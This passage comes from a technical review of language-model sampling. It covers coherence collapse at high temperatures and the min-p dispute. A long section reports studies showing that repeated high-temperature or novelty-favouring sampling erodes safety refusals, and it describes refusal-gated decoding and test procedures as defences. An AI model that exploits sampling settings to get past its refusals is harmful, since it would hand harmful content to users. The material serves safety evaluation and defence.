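Real steps are not independent, because each new token depends on the model's earlier output. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) simulates this with a rule that raises the error rate from $p$ to $1-(1-p)^{\alpha}$ after an improper token, where $\alpha$ is greater than 1. With $p = 0.1\%$ and, for illustration, $\alpha = 10$, the rate is about 1% after one error, 10% after two and 63% after three if the rule applies again after every error. In the simulation, the share of improper tokens climbs quickly once the temperature passes a turning point. Because the rule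 assumes this feedback, the simulation can't show that real models behave this way.

Sinha and colleagues gave real models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong, so old mistakes did not automatically count as new ones.

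The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models without this reasoning step, deleting the history reduced the problem, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve it. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models could keep a counter that only goes up by one over lengths at which they fail to keep the running total.

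These experiments concern wrong numbers across turns, which may behave differently from nonsense within a text. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studied nonsense within a text, using a small model trained on Wikipedia articles, and found that the model often recovered. It wrote only about 1% worse after its own text than after human text, and the gap did not grow as the preceding text lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Replacing 30% of the preceding words with random ones lowered quality by about 10%. After shuffled text, the loss in quality shrank as the model kept writing.

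A simple model is consistent with both results. Let $a$ be the chance per token that coherent text breaks down and $r$ the chance per token that broken text recovers. In the long run, a fraction $a/(a+r)$ of the text is broken. With $a=0.1\%$ and $r=5\%$, this is about 2%. With both at 1%, it is 50%. Raising the temperature probably increases $a$ and lowers $r$, because the sampler keeps drawing unlikely tokens after the text breaks down, which makes recovery harder. If so, coherence should stay high over a range of temperatures and then fall suddenly.

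### Could a novelty reward make it worse?

A sampler that rewards novelty might add another kind of feedback. ESamp steers sampling with its distiller's prediction errors, which are largest in unfamiliar contexts. A garbled phrase would put the language model into unusual internal states, which the distiller would predict badly. The sampler might then favor novel tokens more strongly just when ordinary ones would help the text recover. This is an inference from how the method works, not an experimental result.

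Agents that learn by curiosity have a similar weakness, known as the noisy-TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested agents that earn a reward when they fail to predict what comes next, in a maze with a television that changes channels at random. The agents can never learn to predict the random channels. Even with a perfect model of the maze, their expected reward is the entropy of the next observation, so they seek out the most random thing available.

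Later methods have only partly solved this. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes two proposed remedies. One rewards the agent for reducing its prediction error, so noise it can't learn to predict should stop earning reward. In tests with noise, *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) found that an early version of this remedy ended with a higher average error than random exploration, 2.94 against 2.35. The other, random network distillation, has a network predict the output of a second, fixed network, so the target contains no randomness. But in *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the highest novelty reward for such an agent still came from a screen of white noise that it could watch at any time.

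Random network distillation is the closer parallel to ESamp because ESamp's distiller also imitates a fixed network. The distiller works from the first layer's state, which lacks much of the information that later layers take from the rest of the text, so some of its error may never go away. The 2018 study warns that missing information, or a predictor that is too weak, can cause the same problem as true randomness.

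Two features of ESamp work against such a spiral. Its formula still includes the model's own probability, so a nonsensical token that the model gives a very low probability stays unlikely unless the distiller gives it a far lower one. When the distiller's prediction is vague, the formula acts like a lower temperature, which should help the text recover. The danger arises when the distiller's prediction is confident but wrong.

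A direct test would be to insert the same garbled sentence into a set of texts and continue each one twice, once with ESamp on and once with it off. With ESamp on, the texts should take longer to recover if the feedback is real, and less time if cooling dominates.

### What happened to thirteen models at higher temperatures

The evidence about temperature is much better. La Rosa ran thirteen open-weight models, with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Each model answered the same 50 arithmetic problems from GSM8K and the same 50 ten-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, three times at each temperature. Answers were limited to 512 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on MMLU-Pro. The study included 232,700 graded outputs, counting further runs that compared samplers, software and numerical precision.

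Between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro under plain sampling, and the other seven lost at most 10. The table shows four of the six fragile models, then two of the seven robust ones. A capped output is one that reached the token limit. The last column counts outputs in which the parser, which extracts answers, found no answer. Many outputs were both capped and missing an answer.

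| Model | Accuracy, T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 | Capped, 0.7 → 1.3 | No answer found, 0.7 → 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 38.0% | 10.0% | 11% → 86% | 19% → 81% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 46.7% | 36.0% | 27.3% | 0% → 38% | 5% → 41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.3% | 59.3% | 32.7% | 29% → 43% | 26% → 51% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 39.3% | 40.7% | 22.0% | 47% → 68% | 33% → 70% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.3% | 64.7% | 60.0% | 9% → 20% | 9% → 17% |
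| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 60.7% | 64.7% | 10% → 12% | 11% → 11% |

The lost accuracy came from broken outputs. In the six fragile models, the share of outputs that hit the token limit or could not be parsed rose by 26 to 78 percentage points, while the share of completed wrong answers fell or stayed flat. One output from Llama-3.1 begins with a sensible plan for an accounting problem, then turns into noise that includes "sediment conduit France called coaching" and continues until the token limit.

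Longer answers broke down more often, as we would expect if errors accumulate. At $T=1.3$, 51% of Llama-3.1's outputs reached the length limit on GSM8K and 86% did on MMLU-Pro, where answers are normally about twice as long. If the risk per token were constant, the GSM8K rate would imply about 74% on MMLU-Pro. The higher observed rate could mean that the risk grows as errors build up, but MMLU-Pro is also harder, and some outputs reach the limit simply because they are wordy.

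A high sampling temperature can also make answers less accurate while the text remains readable. At $T=1.3$, Hermes-3's answers in the requested format were 16 points less accurate than its greedy answers to the same questions. Llama-3.1's were as accurate as its greedy answers, but only 19 of its 150 outputs gave an answer in that format.

Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model and differ only in post-training, yet Hermes-3 lost 19 points while Llama-3.1 lost 38. Test results for one version of a model therefore don't transfer to another. La Rosa did not identify which part of the post-training caused the difference.

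The software did not cause the collapse. La Rosa ran most tests in llama.cpp with compressed weights, then repeated some in Hugging Face Transformers. With uncompressed weights, Llama-3.2-3B lost 40 points on GSM8K, compared with 38 in the original test. Such differences are uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the repeat confirms that the collapse recurs but not that it is equally large.

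To see what the broken outputs contained, La Rosa had another language model, Claude Fable 5.1, label 152 outputs from four models, with the source model and temperature hidden. It labelled all eight of Llama-3.1's capped outputs at temperature 1.3 as degenerate, and all eight at 0.7 as coherent reasoning cut short. The counts are less reliable elsewhere. Of 21 capped outputs from robust models at 1.3, only eight were degenerate, and of 26 outputs that the parser could not read, 15 contained a clear answer in an unexpected form. On GSM8K, the parser also counts some nonsense as a wrong answer rather than as unreadable, because it falls back on the last number in the text.

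The main limitation is that each task had only 50 questions. The MMLU-Pro questions were all about business, although a second set from all 14 subjects gave similar results for the three models La Rosa tried. With so few questions, small changes are hard to distinguish from noise. Hermes-3 fell from 46.7% to 36.0% between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 in one run, but scored 42.7% at both in another. La Rosa also switched off the models' reasoning mode. In a small check with it on, Qwen3-8B lost 10 points on MMLU-Pro, so reasoning may not protect a model from the effects of high temperatures the way it protected the Qwen3 models from the effects of earlier wrong answers.

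### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues introduced min-p in *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) and claimed it gave better quality and more diversity than other samplers, especially at high temperatures. They reported that human raters consistently scored it above top-p. The paper was among the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. The original paper had left out a third of the human scores, those for plain sampling. It had also pooled all its settings into one test, including one where top-p kept only the top 10% of the probability. They dropped that setting and compared min-p separately with plain sampling and top-p, on quality and diversity, at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five of these 12 comparisons, but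 after a correction for the number of tests it was significantly better in only one, for quality against plain sampling at $T=3$.

Schaeffer and colleagues then compared samplers on GSM8K, using 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and six cut-offs for each truncation sampler. When every sampler had the same number of settings to try, min-p's best score was about the same as the others'. With a second prompt format, min-p scored higher than the others for two of 12 models. Uneven tuning may explain some of the original results, because in the part that used a language model as judge, min-p had about twice as many settings to try as top-p and ten times as many as plain sampling.

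But each sampler's best score over all temperatures can come from a low temperature, where there is little for any sampler to fix. The comparison therefore shows that min-p does not raise the best accuracy a model can reach, but it leaves open whether min-p reduces the loss in quality when someone chooses to run a model at $T=2$. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the data weakly suggest a benefit at high temperatures, where overall performance is worse.

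La Rosa's results fit both sides. On six robust models at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, the largest gain from any truncation sampler over plain sampling was 3.3 points, and the study could rule out gains above 9 points. At a temperature of 1.3, every truncation sampler improved all four fragile models tested. Llama-3.1's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, averaged over four levels of compression, was 7.0% with plain sampling, 16.0% with top-p, 39.5% with min-p and 48.8% with top-nσ. Plain sampling had scored 47.8% at $T=0.7$, so the gains are real, but they recover accuracy that was lost at the higher temperature. Even robust models collapse at the temperatures of 1.5 to 3 where the original min-p and top-nσ experiments found advantages for those samplers. Gemma-3-12B, for example, had lost 84 points on GSM8K by $T=2$.

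Whether text stays coherent at high temperatures depends largely on whether truncation comes before or after temperature scaling. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), min-p and two other truncation rules kept their usual writing quality up to $T=3$ when the permitted tokens were chosen at $T=1$ and the temperature was applied afterwards. They scored 4.1 to 4.6, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 in the default order, which applies temperature first. Top-p benefited less because it admits many tail tokens even at $T=1$, where it permits an average of 73 tokens per step.

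Truncation makes high temperatures usable, but that doesn't show they are worthwhile. Testing whether they help with novelty requires comparing a truncated sampler at high temperature with plain sampling at $T=1$, on variety as well as quality. Plain sampling at $T=2$ is easy to beat when it produces noise. La Rosa did not measure variety, and in a second human study by Nguyen and colleagues, min-p beat the other samplers only at settings where it scored lower than it did at other settings.

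### A procedure for testing coherence

The following test uses La Rosa's design, with changes for someone who has to approve a sampler.

1. Fix the model version, prompts, token limit, parser, software, and order of temperature and truncation. Choose prompts that resemble the intended use, including some that need the longest outputs.
2. Write down the pass criterion before running anything.
3. Run plain sampling at the current settings as the baseline, then run a range of exploration strengths. Go beyond the strength you intend to use, so that you can see how close it is to a collapse.
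4. Draw several samples per prompt at each strength. For methods such as ESamp, in which samples influence one another, repeat whole batches.
5. Count correct, wrong, capped and unparseable outputs separately. If an output is both capped and unparseable, record both.
6. Read a random selection from each group without knowing which setting produced it.

It helps to compare changes in the number of outputs that reach the length limit, as well as the number itself. OLMo-3 reached the limit on 47% of its MMLU-Pro outputs even at $T=0.7$, mostly because it is wordy. Rerunning capped outputs with twice the limit helps separate wordiness from incoherence, since coherent reasoning will often finish and noise usually won't.

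La Rosa classed a model as fragile if, between 0.7 and 1.3, its accuracy fell by at least 15 points, its capped rate rose by at least 20 points, or its share of answers in the requested format fell by at least 20 points. La Rosa set these thresholds before testing the last four models, three of which met at least one. These thresholds are suitable for finding models that collapse, but too loose for approving a product. An operator might instead require the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the rise in broken outputs to be under 3 points.

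Such a strict criterion needs more data. With 50 prompts, La Rosa's estimate of Llama-3.1's loss had a margin of error of about 10 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so reducing it to 3 points would take about 550. Extra samples of the same prompt help less, because they tend to succeed or fail together. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole prompts, or whole batches if the batches share a distiller. Even if none of 300 independent outputs breaks down, the true breakdown rate could still be 1%.

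The right threshold also depends on what happens to the outputs. If a unit test will discard the failures, a 20% breakage rate still leaves about 51 useful outputs from 64 attempts, which may be acceptable in exchange for more variety. If every output goes straight to a reader, 20% is far too high. A test on short answers is also a poor guide to breakage in long ones, because a sampler that breaks 2% of 200-token answers would break about 18% of 2,000-token answers at the same risk per token.

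In all of La Rosa's runs, changes in the counts of capped and unparseable outputs separated fragile models from robust ones. These counts need no answer key, so they are also useful for monitoring a sampler in deployment. The sampler's log can provide an earlier warning. *p-less Sampling* (2025) records the entropy of each step and the number of tokens left after truncation, and associates high entropy with wordy output that often ends in nonsense.

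### Testing open-ended writing

Stories and essays have no correct answer and nothing for a parser to extract, and a story may reach the token limit simply because it is long. So the four counts have to change, for example to the numbers of texts that are coherent and finished, coherent but cut off, coherent but unrelated to the request, and incoherent.

Ding and colleagues report that text sampled with top-k, top-p or min-p collapses almost completely at temperatures above 2, with a noise rate of more than 90%. Human or model judges should record where each text collapses, as well as whether it does, because the positions let us estimate a rate per token and apply it to other lengths. For example, if 500 stories contain 400,000 coherent tokens in total and 12 of the stories collapse, the rate is 0.003% per token, which implies that about 6% of 2,000-token stories would collapse. If the rate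 is higher later in a text, this estimate will be too low for longer texts.

A language model that judges coherence may mistake unusual writing for broken writing, so its labels should be checked against those of human readers. The readers should label a sample without knowing the sampler settings, and the sample should include both known nonsense and odd but deliberate text, such as experimental poetry. The cases that readers label coherent and the model labels incoherent show how often the model would reject the novelty that the sampler is meant to produce.

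Judging quality requires more care than finding collapses. Ding and colleagues measured how often a judge preferred each sampler's text to greedy output, and Nguyen and colleagues compared each sampler with plain sampling at $T=1$. Schaeffer and colleagues object to such indirect comparisons because a judge may prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Comparing the two samplers directly avoids this problem and needs no more judgements. Reporting the result for every setting also matters, because the choice of settings can reverse the ranking. In the min-p study, the published win rates were 52.01% for min-p and 50.07% for top-p, but another setting of each gave 50.14% and 50.43%.

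## Testing whether refusals survive, and preserving them

A model can produce coherent text that its developer trained it to withhold. Language models usually refuse a harmful request within the first few tokens, and the wording hardly varies. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that 87 of 91 refusals from Qwen2.5-7B on one set of harmful prompts began "I'm sorry, but I" under greedy decoding. Raising the temperature makes less probable openings more likely, just as it does with alternatives to stock metaphors.

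Suppose a refusal has 99.5% of the probability at the first token and an opening that leads to an answer has 0.5%. At $T=2$, the second opening rises to 6.6%. Without truncation, the text after it would often be nonsense and so do little harm, but truncation keeps it readable. Min-p at 0.05 removes the second opening at $T=1$ but lets it through at $T=2$, where the cut-off is looser. Truncating before applying the temperature would remove it at any temperature, but none of the studies below compares the two orders on refusals.

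### How many refusals survive

Howard and colleagues tested seven open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 2,650 prompts from JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak. A model should refuse the 1,300 harmful prompts and answer the 1,350 harmless ones, some of which sound harmful. The researchers used only the plain requests from WildJailbreak, not the disguised ones meant to trick a model.

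Each model answered every prompt once with greedy decoding, then ten times each at temperatures 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, using different random seeds. Answers stopped at 128 tokens, and reasoning modes were off. Every model used a truncation sampler, usually with its developer's recommended settings. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception. In a pilot, its default top-p setting produced degenerate text in 99.97% of outputs at $T=2$, so Howard and colleagues switched it to p-less sampling, which stays coherent at that temperature.

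A panel of three classifiers voted on whether each response was a refusal, and a separate filter identified degenerate text. To check the panel's votes, three of the researchers labelled 50 responses themselves. They agreed with all 25 of the panel's non-refusals, but voted two to one that five of its 25 refusals were not refusals. The count of surviving refusals may therefore be slightly too high.

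The main measure is greedy-refusal preservation: among samples for prompts that a model refuses under greedy decoding, the share that are also coherent refusals. At $T=2$ it averaged 91.9%, ranging from 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B on WildJailbreak to 97.9% for Gemma-4-12B on JailbreakBench.

An average over samples doesn't show what happens when someone draws several answers to one prompt, which is usually why people explore. The any-of-10 rate is the share of refused prompts for which at least one of ten samples is a coherent non-refusal. The table's second column pools the three prompt sets, weighted by the number of prompts each model refused.

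| Model | Refusals lost per sample, T = 2 | Any-of-10, T = 1 | Any-of-10, T = 1.5 | Any-of-10, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.1% | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.9% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15.0% | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 6.3% | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0% | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
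| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

The per-sample and any-of-10 rates can rank models differently. Qwen3.8-27B loses more refusals per sample than Gemma-4-E4B, but Gemma-4-E4B gives at least one non-refusal on more of its prompts. The any-of-10 rates at $T=1$ show that repeated sampling is a risk even at ordinary settings.

The any-of-10 rate matters most when a program ranks its samples by novelty. If nine of ten answers are the same refusal, the tenth is the most novel in the batch, and the program will probably pick it.

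### Why ten samples fail less often than expected

If each sample had an independent 8.1% chance of losing the refusal, we would expect at least one loss in ten samples for

$$1 - (1 - 0.081)^{10} \approx 57\%$$

of prompts. The observed rates run from 14.5% to 38.2%. Part of the gap comes from degenerate text, which counts as a lost refusal in the per-sample figure but not as a non-refusal in the any-of-10 figure. That part seems small, at least for Qwen2.5-7B. On the harmful prompts that this model refused, 6.2% of samples at $T=2$ were coherent non-refusals and only 1.2% were degenerate or impossible to label. Independent failures at 6.2% would still predict 47%, well above the 25.1% observed.

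The rest of the gap arises because failures cluster on certain prompts. For example, if 80% of prompts never failed and the other 20% failed on 40% of samples, the per-sample rate would be 8%. The any-of-10 rate would be about 20%, because ten samples on a vulnerable prompt would almost always include a non-refusal.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) shows where such prompts may lie. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A prompt counted as unstable for a model if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses got the same label. For Llama-3.1-8B, 89% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The boundaries of harm are less clear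 for copyright, which may leave the model's probabilities of refusing and complying closer to even. These categories are rough because Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword.

### A lost refusal is not always a harmful answer

Qwen2.5-7B refused 1,107 prompts under greedy decoding, including 88 it should have answered. A non-refusal can also be harmless, for example when the model answers a safer version of the question. Howard and colleagues examined 31 prompts where the greedy response opened with an offer to help and then declined. Of 310 samples on these prompts at $T=2$, 104 were coherent non-refusals and 31 were harmful.

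High temperature also seldom turns harmless answers into harmful ones. When the greedy response was a harmless non-refusal, only 0.72% to 1.40% of samples at $T=2$ were harmful, depending on the model. So the main safety problem in these tests is the loss of existing refusals. These percentages are per sample, though, and Howard and colleagues do not report how often at least one of ten samples was harmful.

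Tests that search for stock phrases can also make the loss of refusals look far worse than it is, because they miss refusals worded differently. On the harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused, the share of samples that began with a known refusal phrase fell from 72.5% at $T=1$ to 47.3% at $T=2$, but coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. In most of the other samples, the model still refused, but in less familiar words, such as "I would advise against".

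### Refusal-gated decoding, step by step

Howard and colleagues propose checking whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding before sampling at a high temperature. Their method, refusal-gated decoding, works as follows:

1. Process the prompt and keep the intermediate results, so that later steps can reuse them.
2. Decode greedily, one token at a time, and compare the text so far with a list of known refusal openings. The text is compatible if it could still become one of them, as "I" could become "I cannot", or if it already begins with one.
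3. If the text becomes incompatible, stop at once, discard the greedy tokens and sample an answer from the original prompt at the high temperature.
4. If the text is still compatible when the response ends or reaches the length limit, return it as the answer.

Discarding the greedy tokens in step 3 preserves variety. If the program kept them, every sampled answer would start with the model's most probable words. A released prompt gets exactly the same distribution of answers as it would without the gate, because the program starts again from the prompt and the decision to release it does not depend on the sample.

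The list of openings combines a standard set, some handwritten phrases and a few learned for each model. To learn them, Howard and colleagues generated greedy and sampled responses to 1,000 training prompts, half harmful and half benign, and had a classifier label the refusals. They kept openings that the standard set had missed and that belonged to a refusal at least 98% of the time. This added two to 20 openings per model.

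### What the gate achieves and costs

At $T=2$, the gate raised average preservation from 91.9% to 98.3%, about the same as decoding a full greedy response first and checking it. The any-of-10 rates fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. The gate helps with repeated sampling because every attempt at a prompt it catches returns the same refusal.

Most prompts that the models would answer leave the gate after a few tokens. The gate added an average of one to three tokens to these requests and increased the median response time by 2.2% to 4.3%. Decoding a full greedy response first nearly doubled the median response time. These figures are for 128-token answers, and the percentage increase from the gate should be smaller for longer ones because the probe stays short.

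Screening prompts with a guard model, a classifier for unsafe content, preserved a similar share of refusals to refusal-gated decoding but reduced variety more. Howard and colleagues used greedy decoding for the prompts that a guard model called Shieldstral flagged. On JailbreakBench, these included 40% to 53% of the prompts that the models would have answered. Refusal-gated decoding sent at most 2% of such prompts to greedy decoding on each of the three prompt sets.

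A variant predicts the refusal before the model writes anything. After the model has read the prompt, a small logistic classifier reads the hidden state at the last prompt token and estimates the probability $s$ that greedy decoding would refuse. Two thresholds, $\eta_-$ and $\eta_+$, determine what happens next:

- If $s \ge \eta_+$, the program returns the greedy response.
- If $s \le \eta_-$, it samples at the high temperature immediately.
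- Otherwise, it uses the text gate.

Howard and colleagues set $\eta_+$ as low as they could while keeping at least 98% of its extra catches correct, and $\eta_-$ as high as they could while letting no more than 0.5% of refusals skip the gate. Of 500 validation prompts, 205 to 275 went straight to sampling, depending on the model, and the model would have refused at most one of them.

The variant added at most 0.5% to the median response time. For six of the seven models, this figure excludes reading the hidden state and running the classifier, which Howard and colleagues did in advance. When they built both steps into the serving program for Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was only 0.2%. Refusal preservation on WildJailbreak rose from 96.1% to 96.9% for Qwen3.8-27B but fell from 98.5% to 97.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, so the main reason to use the variant is speed.

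### What the gate misses

The gate misses refusals that open in an unexpected way. For Qwen2.5-7B, it released 20.3% of refused prompts to high-temperature sampling, but the model refused most of them again, so only 4.3% of refusals were lost. For Llama-3.1-8B, it released 2.5%, but about 40% of the resulting samples were non-refusals. The gate needs a more complete list of refusal openings for models whose refusals weaken more at high temperature.

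Most of the missed refusals began by changing the subject, objecting to the request, or declining in words not on the list. Only about 8% began as if the model would comply. The list can't include an opening such as "I can help", because many ordinary answers start that way.

The gate also reproduces the mistakes the model makes under greedy decoding. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 73.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts with greedy decoding and 75.7% with the gate at $T=2$, so about a quarter got no refusal in either case. Wrongful refusals also persist, and can become more common than under ordinary sampling. Gemma-4-E4B answered 76.6% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts with ordinary sampling at $T=2$ but only 68.5% with the gate. The gate returns most of the refusals that greedy decoding would give, and the model sometimes refuses the released prompts as well.

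Greedy decoding is not fully repeatable, so the gate can reach different decisions on the same prompt. When Larsen ran greedy decoding five times per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave identical text for 73.4% of prompts and Qwen2.5-7B for 17.6%. The variation probably comes from rounding differences on the graphics processors. Most differences in the text won't affect the opening. In the tests by Howard and colleagues, a changed opening explained 23 of the 715 refusals that the gate missed.

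### Mixed results at lower temperatures

The clearest losses occur at $T=2$. At $T=1$, the models in the same study preserved between 94.0% and 99.7% of their greedy refusals, depending on the model and prompt set. Most of Llama-3.1-8B's losses occurred between $T=1.5$ and $T=2$. On WildJailbreak, it preserved 98.5% of its greedy refusals at $T=1$, 97.5% at $T=1.5$ and 92.1% at $T=2$, so a test that stops at $T=1.5$ would miss most of the drop.

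Larsen tested temperatures between 0 and 1 and found that refusals were less consistent at higher temperatures. The table gives the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds at the same temperature.

| Temperature | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% |
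| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% |

But a model can refuse less consistently without becoming less safe on average. Full compliance was least common at $T=1$, at 3.0% of responses. Larsen suggests that some responses at this temperature were too incoherent to help anyone, but did not test this. Many of the label changes were between refusal and partial compliance, so counting partial compliance as refusal reduced the share of prompts whose labels varied across the 20 responses from 24.9% to 11.4%. Some changes came from the judge, which gave different labels to identical responses for 9 of the 154 prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B repeated its response exactly.

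Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found that the effect of temperature on compliance with unsafe instructions varied between models. They compared $T=0$ with $T=0.7$, using min-p at 0.1, on 440 unsafe instructions. For models based on Llama-3.2-1B, the higher temperature always increased the average share of instructions that the model carried out. For models based on Mistral-7B, it had no discernible effect. The paper does not establish why the results differ, and the models also differ in size.

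Even the Llama result is uncertain for any one model. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned each model five times on the same harmless data with different random seeds, and the ranges of compliance at the two temperatures overlapped heavily. One set of Llama models carried out between 73% and 82% of the instructions, depending only on the training seed. Fine-tuning greatly increased compliance in every case, so a team that fine-tunes a model needs to repeat its refusal tests, even if the sampler stays the same.

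### Reasoning models

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, tested models that write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. As the temperature increased, safety fell for two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Changing the top-p and top-k settings made little difference. They report two scores for $K$ responses to a prompt, where $s_i$ is 1 if response $i$ is safe and 0 if it is not:

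$$\mathrm{Safe@1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i, \qquad \mathrm{Safe@}K = \prod_{i=1}^{K} s_i$$

Safe@1 is the share of responses that are safe, averaged over prompts, and Safe@K is the share of prompts for which all $K$ responses are safe. Safe@5 for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 30% to under 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2.

The two scores can differ greatly even at the developers' recommended settings. On 60 harmful requests, the full DeepSeek-R1 gave safe responses 93.7% of the time, but all five responses were safe for only 78.3% of requests. The 7-billion-parameter version gave safe responses 35.3% of the time, and all five were safe for 15.0% of requests. If its failures had been independent, all five would have been safe for only about 0.5% of requests, so failures cluster by prompt here too.

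These results raise two doubts about using refusal-gated decoding on reasoning models. First, the smaller DeepSeek models give many unsafe responses under greedy decoding, so there are fewer refusals to preserve. Second, a reasoning model's output starts with its reasoning, so a probe of the first few tokens would detect no refusal and release the prompt. Waiting for the final answer would mean decoding the whole chain greedily, which would remove most of the gate's speed advantage.

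Refusal tests should use the same reasoning mode as the deployed system. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that DeepSeek's distilled models were much safer with reasoning off than with it on. Switching reasoning off only for the test could therefore make a model look safer than it is in deployment.

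### Samplers that reward novelty

None of these studies tests refusals under ESamp, OverRIDE or any other sampler that changes token probabilities to favour novelty. The formulas suggest how such samplers might behave, but they can't replace a test.

In the earlier example, a refusal has 99.5% of the probability and an alternative has 0.5%. If ESamp's distiller gives the alternative only 0.05%, the default strength of 0.25 raises the alternative's probability to about 0.9%, whereas doubling the temperature raises it to 6.6%. The effect on a whole answer could be larger, because ESamp acts at every token.

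OverRIDE may be a greater concern because it suppresses the wording of earlier answers to the same prompt. If those answers were refusals, the model might refuse in other words or stop refusing. Only a test can show which, and results for single samples would not be enough because the sampler changes from round to round.

Refusal-gated decoding should in principle work with both samplers, because it decides before sampling starts. Its refusals should stay out of the training data for the distiller or the adapter, so that the sampler does not learn to avoid them.

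### A procedure for testing refusals

The following test adapts the design of Howard and colleagues for someone who has to approve a sampler.

1. Fix the same settings as in the coherence test, plus the system prompt and reasoning mode, as they will be in use.
2. Choose harmful prompts, borderline ones, and harmless ones that sound harmful. Include the topics that the product's users are likely to raise.
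3. Decode every prompt greedily, more than once if the software is not repeatable, and record which prompts the model refuses.
4. Draw $k$ samples per prompt at the current settings and at several exploration strengths, including some above the intended one. Set $k$ to at least the number of answers that the product will draw for one request.
5. Label each output as a coherent refusal, a coherent non-refusal or degenerate text, and record separately whether it is harmful.
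6. Have people label a random selection without knowing the settings, including outputs on which the automatic judges disagree.

Let $N$ be the number of prompts that the model refuses greedily, and let $u_{ij}$ be 1 if sample $j$ for prompt $i$ is a coherent non-refusal and 0 otherwise. The two rates to report are:

$$\text{per-sample} = \frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k} u_{ij}, \qquad \text{any-of-}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\, u_{ij}$$

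Suppose a model refuses 500 prompts and the test draws ten samples for each. If 150 of the 5,000 samples are coherent non-refusals, spread over 40 prompts, the per-sample rate is 3% and the any-of-10 rate is 8%. On those 40 prompts, the model fails 37.5% of the time. Listing the 40 prompts by topic shows whether the failures are mostly on borderline requests or include serious ones. Degenerate text needs to be counted separately, because otherwise a sampler could score well by producing nonsense.

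Ten independent samples per prompt also give estimates for smaller numbers of samples. If $c$ of $n$ samples are non-refusals, the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With two non-refusals in ten samples, the formula gives 78% for five samples. Averaging this value over prompts gives the any-of-5 rate. The formula can't extrapolate beyond $n$, and it doesn't suit methods such as OverRIDE, whose later answers depend on earlier ones. Such methods need repeated runs of the full sequence.

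A majority label over several samples is useful for describing the model's typical behaviour, but it can hide harmful answers, since a prompt with four refusals and one harmful answer still counts as a refusal. Larsen found that one response from Llama-3.1-8B at $T=1$ matched the majority label of five responses for 90.3% of prompts, and that using three responses raised this to 94.8%.

The test should also score the outputs for harmful content on prompts that the model answers under greedy decoding, again using both rates, because testing only refused prompts would miss ordinary answers that turn harmful. It should also report how often the model refuses harmless prompts with and without any protection, since a gate that refuses more often will look safer if only harmful prompts are tested.

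## Exploring with image and molecule generators without leaving the valid region

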